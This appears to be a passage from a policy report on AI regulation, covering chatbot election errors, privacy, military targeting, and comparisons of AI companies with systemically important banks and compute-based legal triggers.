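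This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment. Kim and colleagues also found that when all firms in a simulated job market used one model, applicants who were hired were more likely to get a job they wanted, and people who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias in one shared model may be easier to find and correct than bias spread across many.

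The argument is weaker where the number of places is not fixed. A bank that wrongly refuses one loan does not have to make another, and giving one voter the wrong polling date does not give another voter the right one. Even in hiring, a person whom one faulty model rejects for a year is worse off than any of ten people who each lose one opportunity. Shared errors are therefore a reason to watch for people whom every decision-maker rejects, but they do not prove that society loses a job with each wrongful rejection.

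### Wrong answers about voting

Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools with questions that people often type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The tools also failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

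Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

More than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to chatbots for AI Democracy Projects (2024), and Google's chatbot got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong, PBS reported. A spokesman for Meta, whose model also did badly, called the findings "meaningless" because they did not reflect normal use, according to Fortune (2024). *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots and also found frequent mistakes. One guide listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The two tests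 used different questions, so comparing them does not show how much chatbots have improved.

The chatbots shared only some of these errors. If ChatGPT was wrong one time in ten and Claude one time in three on the same questions, ChatGPT must have avoided at least two-thirds of Claude's mistakes. A voter who asked both would often have noticed a disagreement. But the chatbots all frequently relied on websites that seemed to contain AI-written errors.

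Nobody knows how many people have lost a vote because of a chatbot's wrong answer. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concern elections and voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), but the company does not say how many of those answers were wrong or what users did next. If two million people asked a chatbot how to vote, 5.9% of them (118,000) got a wrong answer, and one in fifty of those acted on it without checking, 2,360 people would lose their vote. Apart from the 5.9%, the figures in this example are invented. MIT researchers studying voters' use of chatbots also think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

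By the UN's three criteria, the harm to each voter is moderate, the number of voters affected is unknown, and the harm can't be undone once the polls close. That is a reason to test chatbots before an election and to let outsiders test the same version voters use.

### Privacy and training data

A chatbot's training data may include information about people who have never used one. Developers collect text from across the internet, including forum posts, court records and family blogs, and seldom ask the people it describes for permission. Faivre and Cen cite studies in which AI systems reproduced parts of their training data, so a private detail from an obscure old web page can reappear in an answer to a stranger.

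A model can also produce false information about people. In 2024 a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, while correctly giving his home town and the number of his children. Because a trained model has no single entry to correct, as an ordinary database would, the developer usually has to block certain answers or train the model again.

For most people the harm is slight, and many will never notice it. But it scores high on the other two criteria, because it may affect nearly everyone who has written or appeared online and is very hard to reverse. Search engines and data brokers already collected personal information without asking, but the difficulty of removing it afterwards is more specific to AI.

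In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies it had downloaded, which the fair-use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* did not cover. This related harm could be given a dollar value because books have owners and a market, whereas a family blog has no licence fee and its author has no lawyer to collect one.

### The school in Minab

The gravest case comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, in which an air strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to old intelligence, ignored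 warnings and too much reliance on AI.

The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time, but nobody has shown publicly that Claude helped to choose the school. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

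Old intelligence can mislead people even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps. AI could make such mistakes more common if officers approve targets faster than they can check them. An investigator would need to know what the system recommended, what data it used and how long anyone spent on the decision to find out whether that happened in Minab.

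Under the United Nations principles, a company whose products are used in war should respect the law of armed conflict and use whatever influence it has over its customer. A company is generally legally complicit only if it knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on a crime. Amodei's answer shows that even the first duty can be difficult to meet. A developer cannot correct a fault that its customer keeps secret, although it can decide before signing a contract what it needs to be told. Bomb makers have the same problem, so the case supports strict duties for military suppliers in general, and for the governments that choose the targets.

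### Why money fits rights badly

Pollution damage can be priced because most people would accept some extra risk in return for enough money. Rights exist partly to rule out such exchanges. If a biased hiring model saves an employer $2 million and a tax on bias costs it $1 million, the employer will pay the tax and keep the model. Discrimination law instead requires the employer to stop discriminating. Faivre and Cen have the same doubt about taxing discrimination as they do about taxing privacy loss.

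The price put on a harm also depends on how rich the victim is. If an economist values a wrongful rejection by the lost salary, rejecting a lawyer for a $150,000 job counts five times as much as rejecting a warehouse worker for a $30,000 one. The figures for deaths are even less consistent. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they set domestic safety rules, but during the Iraq war the American military generally capped its condolence payments for a civilian death at $2,500.

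Effects on rights can still be measured without putting a price on them. A law chapter from Steptoe (2026), which uses a mining company as its main example, recommends a consistent set of indicators drawn from international human rights law. For AI, the three UN criteria offer a basis for choosing what to count.

| Harm | Gravity for each person | Number affected | Can anyone undo it? | What to count |
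|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection by a shared hiring model | Moderate, but serious if repeated | Unknown | Partly, if someone notices soon | People rejected everywhere; selection rates by group for each job |
| Wrong voting information | Loss of a vote | Unknown | Not after the polls close | Answers that could mislead, by chatbot and language |
| Personal data in a model | Usually slight, occasionally severe | Perhaps most people online | Rarely in full | Private details that testers can extract; time taken to correct errors |
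| Wrong target in war | Death | About 120 children in Minab | No | Civilian deaths; AI's part in each decision |

Hiring software can pass a discrimination test overall and still fail it for particular jobs. American regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Across all the pymetrics applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But American guidelines apply the test to each job, and when Bommasani and colleagues did that, 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants.

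Outsiders can already make some of these counts, as they did in the voting tests. Other counts require records that only the developer or its customers hold. Filings to investors are a poor substitute because they mostly describe harm to others as a risk to the company. A duty to give independent researchers access to these records would cost little for companies of this size, and it would help settle whether heavier duties are justified.

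### Social media and credit scoring

Social media has a worse documented record on rights than chatbots do. In 2018 UN investigators found that people had used Facebook to spread hatred in Myanmar, where a military campaign had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers and politicians were mainly to blame, but Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. Nobody has yet linked a chatbot to harm on that scale.

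A chatbot's wrong answer about polling hours is harder to catch and correct than a false post on a social network. Election officials can see the post and reply to it, but a chatbot answers each person in private, so its error may reach thousands of voters before anyone else knows of it.

Credit scoring is the closer precedent for shared errors. American lenders have relied for decades on files from three large credit bureaus, so one wrong entry can hurt a person's applications at several banks. A 2013 Federal Trade Commission study found that about 5% of consumers had mistakes in their files that could make them pay more for a loan. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people the right to see their files and dispute errors, and a lender that rejects someone because of a file must name the bureau that supplied it. Credit bureaus have these duties whatever their size. People rejected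 by a hiring model often do not know that a model was involved. A similar right to be told and to challenge the result would address the worst effect of monoculture without having to define a frontier AI company.

### The EU's due diligence law

The European Union has turned part of the UN's approach into binding law. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies in any industry to look for harm to human rights and the environment and to act on it. An amendment in 2025 delayed the directive, and another in 2026 narrowed it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. The directive also covers non-EU companies with turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU, regardless of how many people they employ.

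Google, Microsoft and Meta easily pass that test. OpenAI and Anthropic probably do too, since a company with $40 billion in annual sales would need to make only about 5% of them in the EU. The French developer Mistral has too few employees to pass.

The directive would have only a limited effect on a frontier AI company that it covered. It applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, so the company would have to examine the treatment of contractors who label its data, and probably its own handling of personal information. Downstream, the directive covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product. It does not make a developer responsible for how an employer screens applicants with its model, or how an army selects targets with it. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029, and the 2026 amendment removed the EU-wide rule on compensation,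 so victims must rely on each member state's law.

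## Are AI companies systemically important in the way large banks are?

A company is systemically important to the degree that its failure or malfunction would damage the wider system. Banks are the obvious comparison because regulators have kept a list of the most important global banks since 2011 and require them to hold extra capital. The evidence so far suggests that customers could replace any one AI company more easily than a large bank, though some of that evidence is old and dependence on AI companies is growing. The AI industry's debts are a separate and more familiar danger.

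### How regulators score global banks

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders stopped trusting other banks, and governments rescued several of them. The rescues created another problem, because a bank whose lenders expect a rescue can borrow cheaply and take bigger risks. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published measures to address both problems and its first list of systemically important banks, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

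The scoring method comes from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives equal weight to five categories:

- Size: everything the bank has lent, invested or promised to lend.
- Interconnectedness: mainly what it owes other financial firms and what they owe it.
- Substitutability: its share of services such as payments and the safekeeping of securities, which customers would struggle to get elsewhere in a hurry.
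- Complexity: derivatives and hard-to-value assets, which make a failed bank slow to wind up.
- Cross-border activity: its claims and debts outside its home country.

The categories contain 13 indicators. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's lending and investments gets 300 points for size. The bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores, and a bank with at least 130 points goes on the list.

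An earlier version of the rules includes a worked example of an invented bank. It gets 250 points for size, 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity and 63 for cross-border activity. It also looks after a fifth of the securities that banks in the sample hold for customers, which raises its substitutability score to 837. The Basel Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because that category had more influence than intended on the overall scores of banks that dominate payments or safekeeping. The cap lowers the invented bank's overall score from 350 to 283.

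The score determines how much extra capital the bank needs. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. The table combines the rates in the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* with the 2026 list of banks, as reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in November 2026 |
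|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's total assets, adjusted so that a safe government bond counts for less than a risky loan. If the invented bank had €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it would need an extra €15 billion of capital, or €20 billion without the cap. Banks listed as systemically important also face closer supervision and stricter rules on how they would be wound up, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

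The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is, so a bank doesn't get a lower score for being cautious. The score also depends on choices about which reasonable supervisors disagree. Migliorato (2025), in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring*, reports that the US Federal Reserve's method gives JPMorgan twice the surcharge that the Basel method does.

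### How the United States designates firms that are not banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of American regulators, place a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council, must find that the company's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

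The Council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. A federal judge cancelled MetLife's designation in 2016, partly because the Council had not weighed the costs, and by 2018 the Council had lifted the other three designations.

In March 2026 the Council proposed new guidance, published in the Federal Register (2026), that would make designation a last resort. If many funds were making the same dangerous kind of loan, the Council would first ask their existing regulators to deal with the practice. It would single out a company only if that did not work. It would also have to show that the expected benefits justified the costs, given how likely the company was to get into trouble. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, notes that this fits the MetLife ruling. Designation would require a threat that could do "severe damage" to the broader economy, a higher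 bar than in the 2023 guidance. The company would also learn what it could do to avoid designation.

ICI, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) said it would make Federal Reserve supervision of such firms "all but impossible". Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks and once worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, defended the cost-benefit test. He said it would let the Council ask whether bank-like regulation would reduce the risks a company poses, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

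The Council could not designate OpenAI or Anthropic under either version, because the law covers only companies whose financial activities account for at least 85% of their revenue or assets. But Gould's question is worth asking about AI companies, and so is whether to start with an activity. For example, a rule requiring banks to have a tested fallback for any AI service used in payments would apply regardless of supplier, so nobody would have to decide which suppliers were systemically important.

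### Bank categories translated for AI companies

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators that financial authorities could measure. Most of them fit into the five bank categories, though the match is not exact.

| Category | Nearest equivalent for an AI company | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of all paid use of AI models | Developers know their own use but publish little |
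| Interconnectedness | Critical services that rest on the company; important institutions that depend on it | A few authorities ask banks |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of alternatives; time needed to switch | Prices and test scores are public, switching times mostly are not |
| Complexity | Customers that buy the model, cloud computing and other tools as one package | Held by suppliers and customers |
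| Cross-border activity | Critical services outside the company's home country | No complete count |

The FSB calls a service critical if its failure could seriously damage a financial firm's survival, its most important operations or its ability to meet legal duties. The same model could be critical when it checks card payments for fraud but would not be when it drafts office emails, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much harm an interruption would cause.

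### Scoring an invented AI company

Suppose there are six frontier developers and one of them is called Alder. All the figures are invented.

| Indicator | Alder | All six developers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: paid use, in trillions of words a month | 24 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Interconnectedness: critical services | 90 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Interconnectedness: important institutions that depend on the developer | 10 | 50 | 2,000 |
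| Substitutability: critical services that would take more than a week to move | 8 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Complexity: large customers that buy a full package | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cross-border: critical services abroad | 21 | 100 | 2,100 |

Alder's two interconnectedness indicators average 2,500. Adding the scores for the other four categories gives 10,000, and dividing by five gives Alder an overall score of 2,000. This calculation leaves out the cap on substitutability, which would make little sense for a company whose importance depends mainly on how hard it is to replace.

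Alder's score is 15 times the level that puts a bank on the global list, but this is very weak evidence of systemic importance because the sample is so small. The average score is 133 when 75 banks share 10,000 points and 1,667 when six developers do, so even a minor developer would probably pass the threshold of 130. So would most companies in a sample of six from any other industry, however unimportant. The method ranks companies within an industry that is assumed to matter. That assumption is fair for banking, but a regulator still needs to find out whether it holds for AI.

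The method could also miss a large improvement in safety. Suppose customers of all six developers arrange and test backups. The number of critical services that would take more than a week to move falls from 40 to 10, and the number that depend on Alder falls from eight to two. Alder still has a fifth of the total, so its score stays at 2,000, even though it could strand three-quarters fewer customers for more than a week. A regulator would learn more from counts, such as how many payment systems would stop if Alder did, and for how long.

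Nobody has the counts needed to score how systemically important AI companies are. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed financial authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, none did so more often, and there was little sign that any had studied in depth how easily banks could switch AI suppliers. Most surveys are sent to banks and not to their AI suppliers, and the banks' answers are hard to compare because some describe an outside model they have adapted as "third-party" and others as "internally developed". A score for the whole economy would also need figures from hospitals, power companies and government offices.

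### How much do customers depend on AI companies?

The FSB considers the surveys by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority among the richest public sources. In 2024, outside suppliers had implemented 33% of the AI uses that British financial firms reported, up from 17% two years earlier. The firms rated only about 16% of these externally supplied uses as highly material to their business, so about 5% of all reported uses were both highly material and supplied from outside.

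However, firms were relying more on a few suppliers. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of the cloud providers named. These figures are two years old, and banks now have access to agents that can do far more than the models of 2024, so the 5% is probably too low today.

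Outages offer more direct evidence, because they usually have technical causes unrelated to what customers are doing at the time. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), a paper the FSB cites, found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and that the size of price movements and the gap between buying and selling prices also changed. Some investors evidently relied on ChatGPT and did not replace it at once. But an hour of reduced trading does little harm, because investors can trade after the outage. Stopping a payment system for an hour would do much more harm.

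Longer interruptions have so far been more a nuisance than a disaster. In June 2025 ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours, and no bank failed or stopped making payments as a result. An outage at Amazon's cloud business that October disrupted banking more, and customers of several British banks had trouble using their accounts. This is consistent with the British survey, since banks had put more of their essential work on the cloud than on AI models.

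### How easily could they switch?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might help guarantee the industry's borrowing, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and if one failed, others would take its place.

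Sacks's argument is strong for ordinary users, because someone who writes letters with ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini within a minute. Many businesses connect to models through software that lets them change supplier without rewriting the whole product. But a bank that uses a model to assess loans must check that a new model does not reject good applicants or break the law, which could take weeks unless the bank has already tested a second model.

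Rivals may also lack the computers to serve everyone at once. Suppose Alder handles 24% of all use and stops one morning, while the other five developers are running at 90% of capacity. Out of every 100 units of work, those five already handle 76 and could manage about 84, so they have room for only 8 of Alder's 24. The other two-thirds of Alder's work would have to wait. Each of Alder's customers could truthfully tell a regulator that it had another developer to switch to, but most could not switch if they all tried at once.

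An outage can also start at a supplier that rival AI companies share. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. A firm that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both. Because of this kind of risk, the FSB wants authorities to look at AI companies' own suppliers, including cloud providers and chip makers.

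Open-weight models are the best protection against the loss of a developer. A hospital that has downloaded one can keep using it if the company that made it goes bankrupt, changes its terms or cuts off the hospital's country. If these models remain six or seven months behind the best closed ones, the hospital loses some ability, but little that it needed half a year earlier. It still needs suitable computers, though, and many customers would rent those from the same few cloud companies. The FSB notes that closed models were more widely used in 2025, although six of the 25 highest-ranked language models that July had open-source licences.

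Most individual customers could readily switch to another AI provider, but it is much less certain that all of them could switch at once. Regulators could test this by asking important institutions to switch off their main model for a day. Banks already run similar exercises for power cuts and the loss of a data centre.

### What if an AI company runs out of money?

An AI company can also damage the financial system by failing to pay its debts, even if all its customers have switched to another model. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread. It also said that share prices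 still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI producing the profits investors expect.

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on 2 November, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. At that pace the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. If revenue doubled every year, they would equal slightly less than the next three years of it. Anthropic's revenue had in fact grown twelvefold in a year, but growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company made an operating loss of $567 million. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge.)

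Other companies may borrow because of these commitments, even though the commitments are not loans themselves. A cloud company that expects Anthropic to rent a data centre for ten years can borrow to build it. If Anthropic stopped paying, the cloud company would still owe its lenders.

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the American think tank New Consensus, describes several ways such losses could reach banks. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, have financed many AI projects, and banks lend to those funds. Some of the loans are secured by AI chips. Suppose a fund lends $80 million against chips worth $100 million and the borrower fails. If the chips then sell for $50 million, the fund loses $30 million. If other lenders are selling chips in the same week and the price falls to $30 million, the fund loses $50 million. New Consensus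 also describes circular deals, in which a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, so one company's failure hurts both.

New Consensus is less convincing when it predicts that a crash is near. It argued that models had reached a "performance plateau" and that customers would not pay for further small improvements. Models have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's revenue suggests that customers will pay for better models. An industry with a useful product can still borrow too much, as railway companies did in the nineteenth century.

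The damage from a crash depends largely on who bears the losses. The fall in technology shares after March 2000 wiped out about $5 trillion, but most of it belonged to shareholders who had not borrowed to invest, and the recession that followed was mild. Losses on American mortgages did far more harm in 2008 because they fell on banks that had borrowed heavily. Regulators therefore need to know how much banks and funds have lent to AI companies, directly or through others. A bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren deals with these credit exposures.

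International rules stop a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to one borrower, but they do less to limit loans to twenty borrowers who all depend on rent from the same AI company. The natural remedy is to make lenders report such links and hold more capital against them. That would protect banks from the failure of an AI company just as it would from the failure of a property developer, without placing any special duty on the AI company.

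### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Unlike a bank, an AI company has no depositors who could start a run. A bank promises to repay its depositors on demand, although the loans it makes with their money may take years to be repaid. Each withdrawal leaves less cash for the remaining depositors, so a worried depositor has good reason to withdraw before the others do. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day.

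If a fifth of Alder's customers leave, it loses about a fifth of its revenue, but the service is no worse for the rest and may even be faster. Investors could still refuse to invest more, and Alder's cloud provider could cut it off if it did not pay its bills. But American bankruptcy law allows an ordinary company to keep operating while a court reorganises its debts, and a judge would have good reason to keep a model running if customers' payments covered the cost of running it.

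A financially healthy AI company can also do a great deal of harm. CrowdStrike was solvent when it sent out its faulty update in 2024, and extra capital would not have prevented the damage. Nor would it prevent a model update from making a fraud detector block legitimate payments, or a model from helping criminals attack banks. Bank capital rules are designed to stop a company from running out of money, but the most serious operational dangers from an AI company could arise while it is well funded.

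The comparison works better for two other parts of bank regulation. Large banks must plan for their own failure, and an AI company could prepare to hand customers over to another supplier, with enough notice and money set aside to keep the service running during the move. Supervisors also collect data on how financial firms depend on one another, because no firm can see the whole network. Likewise, a hospital does not know how many other hospitals use the same model, and the developer may not know what each of them uses it for.

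### Proposals for bank-style oversight

Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, has proposed bank-style oversight for firms with more than 5% of AI computing capacity. Like the Basel score, this simple threshold is based on a company's share of a total, so it could cover at most 19 firms.

However, computing capacity is a better guide to what a company could build than to who relies on it. A law based on capacity would cover a firm that used 6% of the world's AI chips to rank posts on its own social network, even if no bank or hospital bought anything from it, but not a developer with 4% whose model checked half the country's card payments. The law would also have to say whether capacity belongs to the company that owns the chips or the one that rents them. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so the answer could decide which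 of the three the law covers.

New Consensus proposes a legal class of "Systemically Important Technology Institutions", covering major AI and computing providers whose disorderly failure would threaten essential services. If one failed, the government would turn it into a public research utility, funded by levies on the industry. The government would pay only for physical assets and proven intellectual property, so shareholders would get nothing for expected future growth. The computers would keep running rather than being sold in a hurry to a foreign rival or a domestic monopolist. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders also uses the term "systemically important".

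An advantage of the plan is that it settles who bears the loss before anyone asks for a bailout. A levy collected in good years could work much like deposit insurance, whereas one collected after a crash would fall on companies already short of money and might cause the next failure. The utility would also soon need a new model. If free models catch up with today's best within about seven months, a government that bought a failed developer would have to keep spending heavily on research or own a model that customers could soon replace with a free one. It would make more sense to keep the old service open for the few months that hospitals and banks need to switch.

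The European Union has taken a narrower approach in finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors identify the technology suppliers that financial firms depend on most and can inspect them, whether or not those suppliers are at risk of bankruptcy. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If banks move critical work onto OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, supervisors can use the same law to oversee those companies without having to argue that they are like banks.

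## Should special duties attach to the company, the model or the use?

A law on AI can attach duties to the company that develops a model, to the model itself or to whoever uses it. Many countries regulate road haulage in the same three ways. The haulage company needs a licence, each lorry has to pass an inspection, and drivers must slow down near a school. The tests that decide which companies or models an AI law covers are called triggers. Lawmakers have chosen very different ones, and most of them can miss a dangerous model.

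### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the duties to fall on large developers as companies, an approach called entity-based regulation. American law already treats many banks and insurers this way, but it regulates medicines one product at a time. The difference depends on whether the company's later actions can change the product's risk. A pill on a pharmacy shelf does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI company is closer to the bank, because it keeps changing its models, the software around them and the safeguards against misuse.

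The comparison fits a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers. A downloaded model is more like the pill, so testing it before release matters more.

A law that covers only models above a certain size could miss several of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, because they do not come from any single large model. A foreign government might steal a new training method from a careless developer, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. If a developer owns a model that is very good at long tasks but has no secret knowledge of pathogens, and a much weaker model that does, the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Dozens of small models working together might do as much harm as one big model. Such a law could also miss the risks of combining an unreleased model with the company's other systems.

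Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a technical one, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do, and legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, which the trigger would cover, according to Ziosi and co-authors (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law.)

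A company might try to avoid the duties by splitting itself up. Twelve subsidiaries that each spent $100 million would all fall far below the spending threshold, despite spending $1.2 billion together. Banking, bankruptcy and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a split would be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading firms. Deciding which costs count is harder. If the same engineers and computers improve a search engine and train a chatbot, accountants have some freedom in how they divide the costs between the two. Their choice could determine whether a company that spends about $1 billion a year is covered, but it would hardly matter for one that spends $20 billion.

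### How compute thresholds go out of date

Most laws on frontier models use training compute instead. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25, operations. That is almost five times the European Union's threshold and about half of California's.

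Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. It was the basis of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to a later stage of training and to spending longer on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Training compute also doesn't measure how long a model works on a question, although the same model often does better with more time.

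A fixed computing threshold can also cover too much. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will train models above the threshold, and regulators will spend their time on models that are no longer near the frontier. The sponsors of SB 1047 tried to prevent this by also requiring that the computing for a model had cost at least $100 million.

Developers and regulators also have to agree on which operations to count. Suppose the model in the example uses another 1.2 × 10^25 operations in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The developer also spends 3 × 10^25 operations generating artificial training text with an older model, and 2 × 10^25 on runs that crash. The total is 6 × 10^25 if the law counts only the training of the finished model, and 1.1 × 10^26 if it counts everything. California's law includes reinforcement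 learning but does not mention artificial text or crashed runs, so a company would have good reason to report the lower figure. Other states could count differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic provided the best evidence so far that the American thresholds are out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. Those below that level included some that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the website LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with California's definition.

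凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that rules triggered only by 10^26 training operations could miss capable models. He said that relying on this trigger had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and someone replying to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to bring the whole company under California's law. But the law requires a safety report only when a company releases a model above that threshold, so Anthropic could release a frontier model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations without publishing a report. The disclosure therefore supports Ball and Ramakrishnan in two ways. Compute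 is a poor guide to which models are at the frontier, and a law that covers the right company can still miss some of its frontier models if the duties also depend on compute.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient. Outsiders cannot easily check that, since developers usually keep their figures secret. The lower threshold would close most of the present gap, but another tenfold gain in efficiency would reopen it.

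Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on loss, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but described drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a legal trigger based on loss alone would not account for any abilities gained at that stage.

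### Why a danger test can discourage testing

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a law covered any model that is dangerous, developers would have a reason not to find out whether theirs were. For example, a company might suspect that its model could help someone make a pathogen. If a proper study cost $2 million and a positive result brought new legal duties costing $20 million, a company that cared only about money would save up to $22 million by not doing the study. The public would also learn less about these risks, because it currently relies on the large developers for much of what it knows about them.

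Researchers also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Some dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to help answer such questions, so they think it unwise to make a law's coverage depend on the answers.

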